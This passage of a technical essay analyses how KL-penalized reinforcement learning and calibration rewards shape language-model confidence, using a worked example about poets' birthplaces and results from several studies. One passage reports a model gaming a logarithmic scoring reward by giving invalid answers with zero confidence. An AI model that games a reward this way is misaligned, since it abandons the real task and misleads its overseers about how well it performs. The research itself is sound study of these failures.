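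GX-Chen and colleagues class large language models as flexible. On their account, when a model is concentrated, it is usually because its target was concentrated, not because the model failed to match it. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that the regularizer determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

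Treating a language model as fully flexible is reasonable for a single prompt, because the model can adjust the probability of every next token. It is less reasonable across prompts that the model cannot tell apart, which are the prompts where reward maximization causes miscalibration. In the poets example, with a correctness reward and β = 0.1, the target distribution for each poet gives the true birthplace a probability above 0.999. A model that knows nothing about the individual poets has to use one distribution for all of them, so it cannot match these targets.

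The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal here. The distribution with the lowest average reverse KL to the individual targets gives the capital a probability of 0.975, as calculated earlier. The distribution with the lowest average forward KL is the average of the targets, which matches the true shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and so is perfectly calibrated. The textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL therefore holds in the case that matters most for calibration, although GX-Chen and colleagues are right that it doesn't explain why a model prefers one good answer to another on a single prompt.

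Minimizing forward KL toward the target amounts to cross-entropy training on samples from it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that some existing methods approximate this by generating many responses, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning on them. The probabilities the model learns depend on how the responses are filtered. If the developer keeps one right answer per poet, the model learns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the developer instead samples the same number of attempts for each poet and keeps every right one, poets from the capital contribute more examples, because the reference model guesses the capital more often. The model learns probabilities proportional to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so it gives the capital a probability of 0.78.

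### What a forward-KL penalty would change

Replacing the penalty with a forward KL, β D(π₀ ‖ π), does not turn training into forward-KL matching. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the new objective is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. The new penalty does change the optimum, which becomes

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. (This assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward.) Under the reverse-KL penalty, a lower reward reduces a response's probability exponentially. Under the forward-KL penalty, it only increases the number that divides the response's reference probability.

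The difference is easiest to see in the odds between two responses. GX-Chen and colleagues take two that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards that differ by 0.1. They set β to 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. By the reverse-KL formula given earlier, the better response is then e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. If these are the only two responses, the forward-KL formula gives a ratio of about 200. Under both penalties, the better response gets more than 99% of the probability.

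No training run reaches a ratio of 10⁴³, since the losing response would disappear from the samples long before then. The ratio is that large because a penalty of this size does little to offset the reward. A moderate β balances reward against likelihood under the reference model. In a simulation with 100 possible outcomes, the reference model made a good outcome with a reward of 0.75 about 6.7 times as likely as another with a reward of 1. The odds formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at β = 0.132. The simulated model favored the outcome with the lower reward at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

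A forward-KL penalty reduces overconfidence for the poets but doesn't remove it. The table gives the probability of the capital at the optimum when the reward is for correctness and the reference model is calibrated.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.988 |

The strength of the penalty has more effect than its direction, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but the direction also matters. At β = 0.01, the forward-KL version leaves the other two birthplaces a combined probability of about 0.012, while the reverse-KL version leaves them almost nothing.

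When two responses earn the same reward, both the reverse-KL and forward-KL penalties keep the odds that the reference model gave them. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary objective ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start.

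The result, which they present as support for their theory, is more extreme than the theory predicts. The optimum keeps the odds of 1 versus 2 at their initial value, but these runs drove the odds to an extreme. Some runs evidently settled on 2, and no penalized optimum would raise the odds of the initially less likely number. The more likely explanation is the feedback that Sinha and colleagues described, in which the more probable answer gets larger updates, combined with a penalty too weak to correct it. The model therefore overshot the optimum in these runs, which a stronger penalty should help prevent.

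GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, adjusting the rewards so that the target distribution gives every response above a quality threshold the same probability. They report more varied output with either penalty. Equalizing probability among good answers would not calibrate the poets model, because each poet has only one right birthplace.

### Evidence that reverse KL narrows models

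Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest experimental case against reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. In one demonstration, they built a model that answered database questions in several styles. It still used several after reinforcement learning with a forward-KL penalty, but only one after training with a reverse-KL penalty.

The method only penalizes divergence from the reference model on questions that model solves in at least six of eight attempts (seven for some models), and uses only the reward on harder questions. The forward-KL version needs just one stored response from the reference model for each easy question, and keeps the question only if that response is correct. This amounts to cross-entropy training on the model's own earlier correct responses.

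They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and measured greedy accuracy (the accuracy of the model's single most probable output) and Pass@k (the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts). Bird tests the training task, Spider tests queries for other databases, and the last column averages six math tests with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Math, Pass@k |
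|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on easy questions | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On the training task, the reverse-KL penalty preserved as much coverage as forward KL and more than no penalty. But outside that task, it did no better than plain GRPO on Spider and worse than no penalty on math.

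This comparison changes both the direction of the KL penalty and how it is combined with the reward. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty alongside the reward, while the forward-KL run didn't apply the reward to the easy questions. Li, Hao and colleagues provide a better test of direction, using the same kind of split with a family of divergences between reverse and forward KL. As they moved toward forward KL, Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 and then 83.6, and full forward KL reached 85.7. Direction therefore seems to matter for retaining abilities outside the training task, but the result may depend on the model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math, the reverse-KL version averaged 68.0 on Pass@k, compared with 67.7 for plain GRPO and 65.4 for the starting model.

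None of these experiments measured calibration, and a fall in Pass@16 is only weak evidence of overconfidence. A model that repeats one wrong answer in all sixteen attempts fails Pass@16 and assigns that answer high probability, but a model that gives sixteen different wrong answers also fails, with low confidence in each.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several penalty strengths in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its score on a set of competition problems peaked, then continued training with a penalty for diverging from that best version. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the score still eventually declined, but later. At β = 1 it held steady, but the model stopped improving. The results were similar with two ways of estimating the divergence, which matters because GRPO's usual estimate may have the gradient of a forward KL rather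 than a reverse KL.

They also found that a larger β reduced the reverse KL between the trained model and the reference model much more than the forward KL. They interpreted this as evidence that the model had dropped some of the reference model's solutions because reverse KL is mode-seeking. But a model that matches its target exactly can show a similar gap. In the poets example at β = 0.1, the exact optimum has a reverse KL of 0.41 from the reference model and a forward KL of 0.91. The gap shows that probability has become concentrated, but it doesn't show whether the implicit divergence or the target caused this.

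Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL more directly. They note that maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL toward a distribution proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is the weight on the bonus. They argue that as α shrinks to zero, this distribution concentrates on the single best response, so GRPO must be mode-seeking. But it concentrates on one response only if that response has a strictly higher reward than every other. With a 0-or-1 reward, it spreads evenly over all correct responses.

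Their alternative adds a term to GRPO that compares the model's relative preferences among a group of attempts with a target based on the attempts' rewards. On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, it raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a standard solver's. Average accuracy on six math tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These gains are weak evidence about the effect of KL direction, because the added term is a squared error that only approximates forward KL. The new method also had lower entropy than GRPO, so a wider spread of probability doesn't obviously explain the improvement. Here too, the experiments measured solution quality, not calibration.

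### A test that measured calibration

The most direct evidence comes from *CARE-RFT*, in which Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on math problems using GRPO, with and without a reverse-KL penalty (β = 0.04). They measured ECE on TruthfulQA, defining confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. They also trained versions that learned only from successful attempts or only from failed ones.

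| Training | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.102 |
| All attempts, no penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.210 |
| All attempts, penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| Successes only, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.190 |
| Successes only, penalty | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.142 |
| Failures only, no penalty | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.242 |
| Failures only, penalty | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.171 |

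ECE rose by 0.108 without the penalty and by 0.023 with it. The penalized version had the lower ECE in all six combinations of model and algorithm tested, which included two other algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the penalty kept ECE between 0.088 and 0.095, close to the starting value of 0.089, while the versions without it reached 0.145 to 0.151. These results suggest that the penalty limits the loss of calibration, because removing it should have lowered ECE if it were the cause.

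However, the experiment doesn't show that the penalty worked by preventing concentration, because the penalty may have protected calibration mainly by preserving the model's factual accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 14 points, and lower accuracy will raise ECE even if confidence never changes. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so the unpenalized model's average confidence was at most 0.35 + 0.21, or 0.56, if the reported accuracy applies to the answers used for ECE. The starting model's average confidence was between 0.39 and 0.59, so it may not have risen at all.

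Li, Cao and colleagues found that token entropy fell almost to zero during GRPO without the penalty and leveled off much higher with it. This is good evidence that, without the penalty, token probabilities became concentrated in the text the model was training on. The ECE figures come from factual questions it was not trained on, so the link between this concentration and ECE remains an inference.

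The runs trained only on failures are harder for a concentration account to explain. Li, Cao and colleagues report that these models became underconfident, giving even correct answers with low agreement. Under the idealized equations for reward maximization, training on failures should instead sharpen the model, as training on successes should. Lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same as raising the total probability of right ones, so on any one question the average updates from successes and failures point in the same direction.

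In practice, an update from a failure lowers the probability of one particular text and spreads what it removes over everything else the model might write, including nonsense. Li, Cao and colleagues add that it penalizes every token in a failed attempt, including those in correct steps. This looks more like forgetting than concentration, and MATH accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.29. (Underconfidence is probably not the whole story. With an accuracy of 0.31, it would produce an ECE of 0.242 on its own only if average confidence were 0.07, and the most common of ten answers always has a share of at least 0.1.)

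The penalty reduced ECE for both kinds of partial training, whether the model had become too confident or not confident enough. This fits the explanation that the penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that was already fairly well calibrated.

This protection lowered MATH accuracy, which reached 0.51 with the penalty and 0.61 without it. Li, Cao and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by changing what the penalty compares. They measured the model's divergence from a mixture of 80% its own current distribution and 20% the reference model. The ordinary penalty can grow without limit for a token to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Because the mixture always includes 80% of the model's own probability, the new penalty is at most log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, per token. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this version reached 0.60 on MATH with an ECE of 0.132.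 Getting better at math therefore did not require the loss of calibration seen in the original run.

The results of *CARE-RFT* conflict with those of Li, Hao and colleagues in *The Choice of Divergence* on whether the penalty protects performance outside the training domain. In *CARE-RFT*, a penalty applied during math training protected performance on unrelated factual questions, but in *The Choice of Divergence*, one applied during database training did not protect math performance. The second study used a coefficient of 0.01, a quarter of the one in *CARE-RFT*, because the model learned less well with values above 0.02. It also started from an instruction-tuned model and measured how many problems the model solved when given many attempts. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Neither study varied the strength of the penalty while measuring ECE.

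### Does forward KL fail too?

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026), Huang, Xu and Li reject both sides of the argument about direction. They group a model's responses into strategies, sets of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. On math problems, these strategies roughly matched distinct solution methods. Huang, Xu and Li argue that GRPO and its relatives push nearly all probability onto one strategy, and that accuracy eventually collapses because a model needs several strategies to solve varied problems.

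They then prove that no fixed penalty can always prevent this. Whether the penalty uses reverse KL, forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of both), the best strategy receives nearly all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough compared with β. The proof follows from the form of the optimal distribution under each penalty, which for reverse KL is the usual exponential formula.

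"Large enough" hides a big difference. Suppose the reference model uses four strategies equally often, and one of them earns a higher reward than the other three, which are tied. Solving the equations for each optimum gives the lead at which the best strategy takes 99% of the probability:

| Penalty | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.1 × β |
| Reverse KL | 5.7 × β |
| Forward KL | 75 × β |

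With a lead of 0.1, reverse KL allows this much concentration once β falls below about 0.018, while forward KL prevents it until β falls below about 0.0013. The gap is wider for 99.9%. As the remaining probability shrinks, the required lead grows logarithmically under reverse KL, to 8 × β, but in inverse proportion to that probability under forward KL, to about 750 × β. At the values of β that developers commonly use, forward KL would often prevent a collapse that reverse KL allows. Jensen–Shannon divergence performs worst at a given β because it cannot exceed log 2, which limits the penalty even for complete collapse.

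The theorem also depends on the strategies having different rewards, because equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged. Strategies that all sometimes reach the right answer usually differ in how often they do, so their average rewards usually differ too, as they did for the three birthplaces.

The broader theory of collapse is less well supported. According to one theorem, almost all the probability moves to a single strategy in far fewer steps than a response has tokens. The proof of another theorem assumes that the probability of any response barely changes over a period that includes those steps. Huang, Xu and Li treat this conflict as an explanation for the sudden drop in accuracy, but it could equally mean that one of their approximations fails.

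In the experiments, accuracy did drop abruptly late in training, with or without a penalty. For Qwen3-4B on a 2026 math competition, GRPO scored 43.3% both with and without a KL penalty, and 40.0% with Jensen–Shannon divergence. None of the five baselines used a forward-KL penalty, so only the calculation supports the claim that forward KL fails.

Huang, Xu and Li's own remedy reached 56.7%. It prompts the model with four different solution methods for each problem and penalizes uneven growth among them, using the forward KL from an even split to the model's relative gains. So even this alternative relies on forward KL's tendency to keep some probability on every option. They did not measure calibration, and keeping several methods in use would not necessarily improve it. If all four methods lead to the same wrong answer, a model that uses them equally often still puts all its probability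 on that answer.

### If the penalty protects calibration

The evidence favors the view that the reverse-KL penalty limits the calibration loss. The reward pushes the model toward overconfidence, and the penalty counteracts this by an amount that depends on β. Reverse KL does contribute to the loss in a narrower sense, because minimizing it toward the target makes the model overconfident on questions it can't tell apart. Removing the penalty doesn't avoid this, since maximizing reward alone produces an even more extreme answer on the same questions.

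*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the reverse-KL penalty depends on the trained model and the reference model but not on which answers are correct. It therefore preserves whatever calibration the reference model had, good or bad. If the reference is a finished chat model that is already overconfident, the penalty will help keep the trained model overconfident.

The objective also does not guarantee much protection at ordinary penalty strengths. At the optimum, the divergence from the reference model cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β, because otherwise the reference model would score higher on the objective. By Pinsker's inequality, any answer's probability can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the average reward rises by 0.1 and β is 1, no answer's average probability over the training questions can change by more than about 0.22.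 If β is 0.04, the limit is above 1, so it does not restrict the change. The penalty therefore does not guarantee the protection that Li, Cao and colleagues measured in their runs at 0.04.

A stronger penalty would give a firmer guarantee but let the model learn less. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives an example from training models to follow checkable writing instructions. At β = 0.05, response quality stayed at the starting model's level, but the instruction-following score rose only from 22.2 to 23.0.

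Some training recipes weaken the penalty further by periodically replacing the reference model with the current model, an option that Huang, Wu and colleagues include in their method. If the rewards stay the same and each stage reaches its optimum, n stages at strength β lead to the same distribution as one stage at β/n. For the poets, ten stages at β = 1 would raise the probability of the capital from 0.68 to 0.975, even though the penalty looks strong at each stage.

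Preference training usually keeps a penalty, while many outcome-training recipes drop it. If outcome-trained models turn out to be worse calibrated, the cause could be the missing penalty rather than the checker. Using the same β for both would not rule this out, because the optimum depends on the reward differences divided by β. A fair test would have to match that ratio, start both from the same reference model and keep that reference fixed throughout training.

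## Does concentration on a few answers explain overconfident statements?

Maximizing expected reward concentrates a model's probability on the answers that score best, but the model doesn't have to say it is sure of them, because an answer and a stated confidence are separate pieces of text. Suppose 60% of a country's minor poets were born in its capital. If a model names the capital as the birthplace of every one of them and adds "60%" each time, its answer probability is 1, which is 0.4 too high, but its stated confidence is right. Whether training leads the model to say "60%" or "100%" depends on how the stated number affects the reward.

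### Rewarding the stated number

Suppose a model gives an answer that is right with probability p, states a confidence q, and pays a penalty equal to the Brier score. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For the capital, with p = 0.6:

| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
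| Expected penalty | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Varying the stated confidence doesn't help. A model that says 50% half the time and 70% otherwise states the right confidence on average, but its expected penalty is 0.25, which is higher than if it wrote "60%" every time. Always writing "60%" is the best policy, so reward maximization concentrates all the probability on one number, as it does on one answer, and that number is calibrated.

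The Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could avoid it completely by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance of being right earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. That comes to 0.36 for the capital, 0.09 for the second city and 0.01 for the port, so the best policy is still to name the capital every time, now with "60%" attached. Damani and colleagues prove the general result: the reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability.

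The proof requires a bounded scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, naming the capital with 60% confidence gets an average reward of −0.07, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence gets 0. An honest answer gets a higher average reward than the absurd one only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. In a small prediction task with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its ECE was perfect but its accuracy was zero. Training with the logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse on real questions, where the results were only slightly worse than with the Brier score.

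### Calibration rewards in practice

Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, that division left models miscalibrated even though the reward was a proper score, while models trained with PPO and RLOO stayed calibrated.

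The paper compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, using stated confidence in both cases. The unfamiliar tasks were six sets of trivia, science, math and common-sense questions.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
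| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After plain outcome training, ECE equaled one minus the accuracy on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar tasks, which is what a model would score by saying "100%" every time. The model's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence statements contained no information about which answers were wrong. RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar tasks. When Damani and colleagues trained on math problems instead, ECE on math was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, it was 0.49 and 0.25, respectively.

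The plain model was never trained to state its confidence, and RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving the number. The analysis explains little of the difference in calibration. Prompting the plain model to write one lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and omitting it from the RLCR model's responses raised ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

The evidence that a plain correctness reward worsens the calibration of stated confidence is weaker than the evidence that RLCR improves it. Training with the plain reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA itself, because accuracy rose by 23 points. ECE rose by 0.06 on unfamiliar tasks, but it changed by no more than 0.01 in two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

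Damani and colleagues also measured the plain model's answer probability, the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. It was as overconfident as the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. But its AUROC was 0.72, so it still distinguished many right answers from wrong ones, which the stated confidence did not. Concentration on a few answers therefore can't fully explain why the stated confidence was uninformative.

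### Concentrated answers with calibrated statements

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* by measuring both the variety of a model's answers and the calibration of its stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with each reward and sampled three answers to each question. One task was medical diagnosis from a list of symptoms, where several diagnoses could count as correct.

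| Task and reward | Different answers in three samples | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, correctness | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| Diagnosis, RLCR | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, correctness | 1.8 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, RLCR | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Programming, correctness | 2.1 | 0.56 |
| Programming, RLCR | 2.1 | 0.53 |

On the diagnosis task, the RLCR model repeated its answers more than the plain model did, yet its stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. On the HotpotQA questions, the two models gave equally varied answers but differed greatly in calibration. A model's overconfidence can therefore vary independently of how concentrated its answers are. The programming results also show that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration.

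Puri and colleagues then trained models to write several different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. In the poets example, the ideal response would be "capital 60%, second city 30%, port 10%". A model that always gave this response would have a completely concentrated output distribution, but the text would still describe its uncertainty accurately.

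On the diagnosis task, the trained model found 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from the single-answer RLCR model. The ECE of its first answer was 0.01, but that answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On the HotpotQA questions, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than the single-answer model's 0.13. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to give confidences that add up to 1. Good calibration would require a lower total, because the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

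### Why statements stay near the top of the scale

A proper score can reward calibrated statements only if the model generates them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidences from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% were below 0.5, and the models stated high confidence in wrong answers too. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model mostly moved probability among a few numbers that it stated often. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only about 10 points lower.

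They trace the problem to the multiplier that Sinha and colleagues identified for answers, which also slows learning about numbers that the model rarely states. Suppose a model that is right 60% of the time states "90%" in 98% of its responses and "60%" in the rest. "60%" earns a better reward, but its score rises about 13 times more slowly than it would if the model used the two numbers equally often. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that "60%" never appears. This is the best support for the common-cause view in the work on stated confidence, because the same feature of expected-reward training that makes a leading answer pull ahead also slows the correction of overconfidence.

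Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, those 30 get a target of 0.8 and the other 20 get 0.3, which averages to 0.6. They then choose the same number of training examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence from all the examples, but the reasoning only from correct ones.

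The results for Qwen3-8B average eight math tests and eight tests of other kinds.

| Training | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

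After CalibSFT and RLCR, the model used about 87 different numbers per math test, up from 16 with RLCR alone. Average ECE also fell with four other calibration methods that Wang and colleagues tried. This fits their explanation. But the fine-tuning improved the model's initial calibration as well as widening its range of numbers, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from exploration.

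*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is sampling the confidence number at all. If a model's stated confidence varies at random between responses, its expected Brier penalty includes the variance of that number, as in the example of alternating between 50% and 70%. Each reward also scores only the number the model wrote, so training has to compare many noisy samples to find out whether a slightly higher or lower number would have been better.

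Their method, CREDO, reads confidence from the probabilities of two special tokens that stand for high and low confidence:

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

This is close to a trained form of self-evaluation. The value is continuous, and a squared-error loss adjusts it without going through a reward. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose correctness differed most from the model's confidence. The table compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B, with results for each averaged over three runs.

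| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Code accuracy | Code ECE | Code AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

To separate sampling noise from overconfidence, Fan and colleagues took the plain model, without retraining it, and replaced the confidence number it wrote with the probability-weighted average of all the digits it might have written. On math, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, but ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192. Sampling had hidden information about which answers were wrong, but it caused little of the overconfidence.

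They also kept the two tokens but trained them only through the reward, and ECE on math rose from 0.094 to 0.262 in a single run. This may exaggerate how much learning from samples harms calibration. In the full method, the reward depends on the two tokens' probabilities and is the same whichever token the model samples. If that was also true in this run, the reward couldn't push those probabilities in the right direction.

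Calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains difficult. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on other reasoning and factual questions. ECE was 0.48 after plain outcome training and 0.22 after RLCR. RLCR also lowered math accuracy relative to the correctness reward, a drop that the proof of its optimum doesn't predict. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for a Llama model.

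RL-ARC asks the model for a separate confidence r in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of r² when the answer is wrong, and a multiple of the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. ECE on the unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.17, and the loss of accuracy on math shrank to between 0.3 and 3 points. But the combined reward is no longer a proper score for the answer's confidence. If both multiples equal λ, the best number to state is

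p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is always below p when the outcome is uncertain. With λ = 0.5, a model that is right 60% of the time should say 54%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a push toward lower numbers, which helps models that start out too confident.

### Overconfidence before outcome training

If concentration during outcome training caused overconfident statements, the statements should become much more confident during that training. The published figures allow a rough check, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The table gives the sum before and after training on correctness alone.

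| Study and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Damani and colleagues, unfamiliar tasks | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues, math | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues, other tests | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Fan and colleagues, math | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, math | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.85 | 0.95 |

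Average stated confidence was probably around 0.9 before this training. It rose by at most about 0.1, and on code it seems to have fallen. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so its early overconfidence could come from earlier rewards. But Damani and colleagues started from a base model with no reward training, and its stated confidence was already high. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the answer probabilities of such models are usually well calibrated for short answers. High stated confidence therefore seems to come at least partly from the text that models learn to imitate.

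### What the common cause can explain

Supporters of the common-cause view can correctly reply that RLCR, CREDO and the other methods all change the training objective, so none of them shows that an ordinary correctness reward leaves answers spread out. RLCR's mathematics supports this reply. Its expected reward is p², so the best policy without a KL penalty still puts all the probability on one answer. The Brier term calibrates the confidence stated with that answer but doesn't reduce the concentration.

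However, the reply supports only a narrower claim than the one at issue. The plain and RLCR runs both maximized expected reward with the same algorithm, but their stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and 0.03, respectively. Maximizing expected reward is therefore not enough to make statements overconfident. This also requires a reward that either doesn't depend on the stated number, which leaves existing overconfidence uncorrected, or is higher for high numbers, as with reward models that score confident wording higher.

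How much of the calibration loss reward maximization explains depends on what calibration means. If it refers to the probabilities of a model's answers, reward maximization explains the loss directly, as the poets example showed, even when training also rewards honest statements.

Concentration explains stated confidence at most indirectly. Training might sharpen a model's choice of numbers along with its choice of answers. If a model says "95%" in 70% of its responses and "50%" in the rest, its average is about 82%, and sharpening would move that average toward 95%. But if "50%" were the more common choice, the same sharpening would lower the average. Concentration can make a model's most common number even more common, but it doesn't explain why that number is high. The multiplier also helps explain why a high number is hard to change once training includes a calibration reward.

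For self-evaluation, the prediction depends on whether training rewards the model's verdicts on its own answers. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the model outputs "True" with probability s. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1. Self-evaluation would then become overconfident for the same reason as answer probability. A squared-error loss like CREDO's, with correctness as its target, would instead be lowest at s = 0.6. Ordinary outcome training rewards answers and not verdicts, so its effect on self-evaluation can't be predicted directly from its objective. The information needed for good self-evaluation can survive that training. In an otherwise ordinary GRPO run on math, Fan and colleagues trained a separate output to predict whether each answer was right, and it reached an AUROC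 of 0.902.

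## What direct comparisons of the two kinds of training show

Most studies so far measured only one kind of training, and their figures are hard to compare. The preference-trained models that Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested had an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20, while Ma and colleagues report 0.362 for Qwen3-8B after GRPO. This difference may not mean that outcome training does twice the damage, because the studies used different models and measured calibration differently. The first figures come from the probability of a single letter on multiple-choice questions. The second comes from the probability of a long response to competition math, counts only overconfident bins, and follows training without a KL penalty.

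Accuracy also distorts such comparisons, because ECE can fall just because accuracy rises. When Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.79 to 0.38 because its accuracy rose from 16% to 62%. Its average stated confidence probably rose from about 0.95 to almost 1, and its AUROC slipped from 0.55 to 0.51, but ECE alone would make the training look like a large improvement in calibration.

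A useful comparison needs the same starting model, the same questions and the same way of measuring confidence for both kinds of training, and it should report both ECE and AUROC.

### Three objectives on the same data

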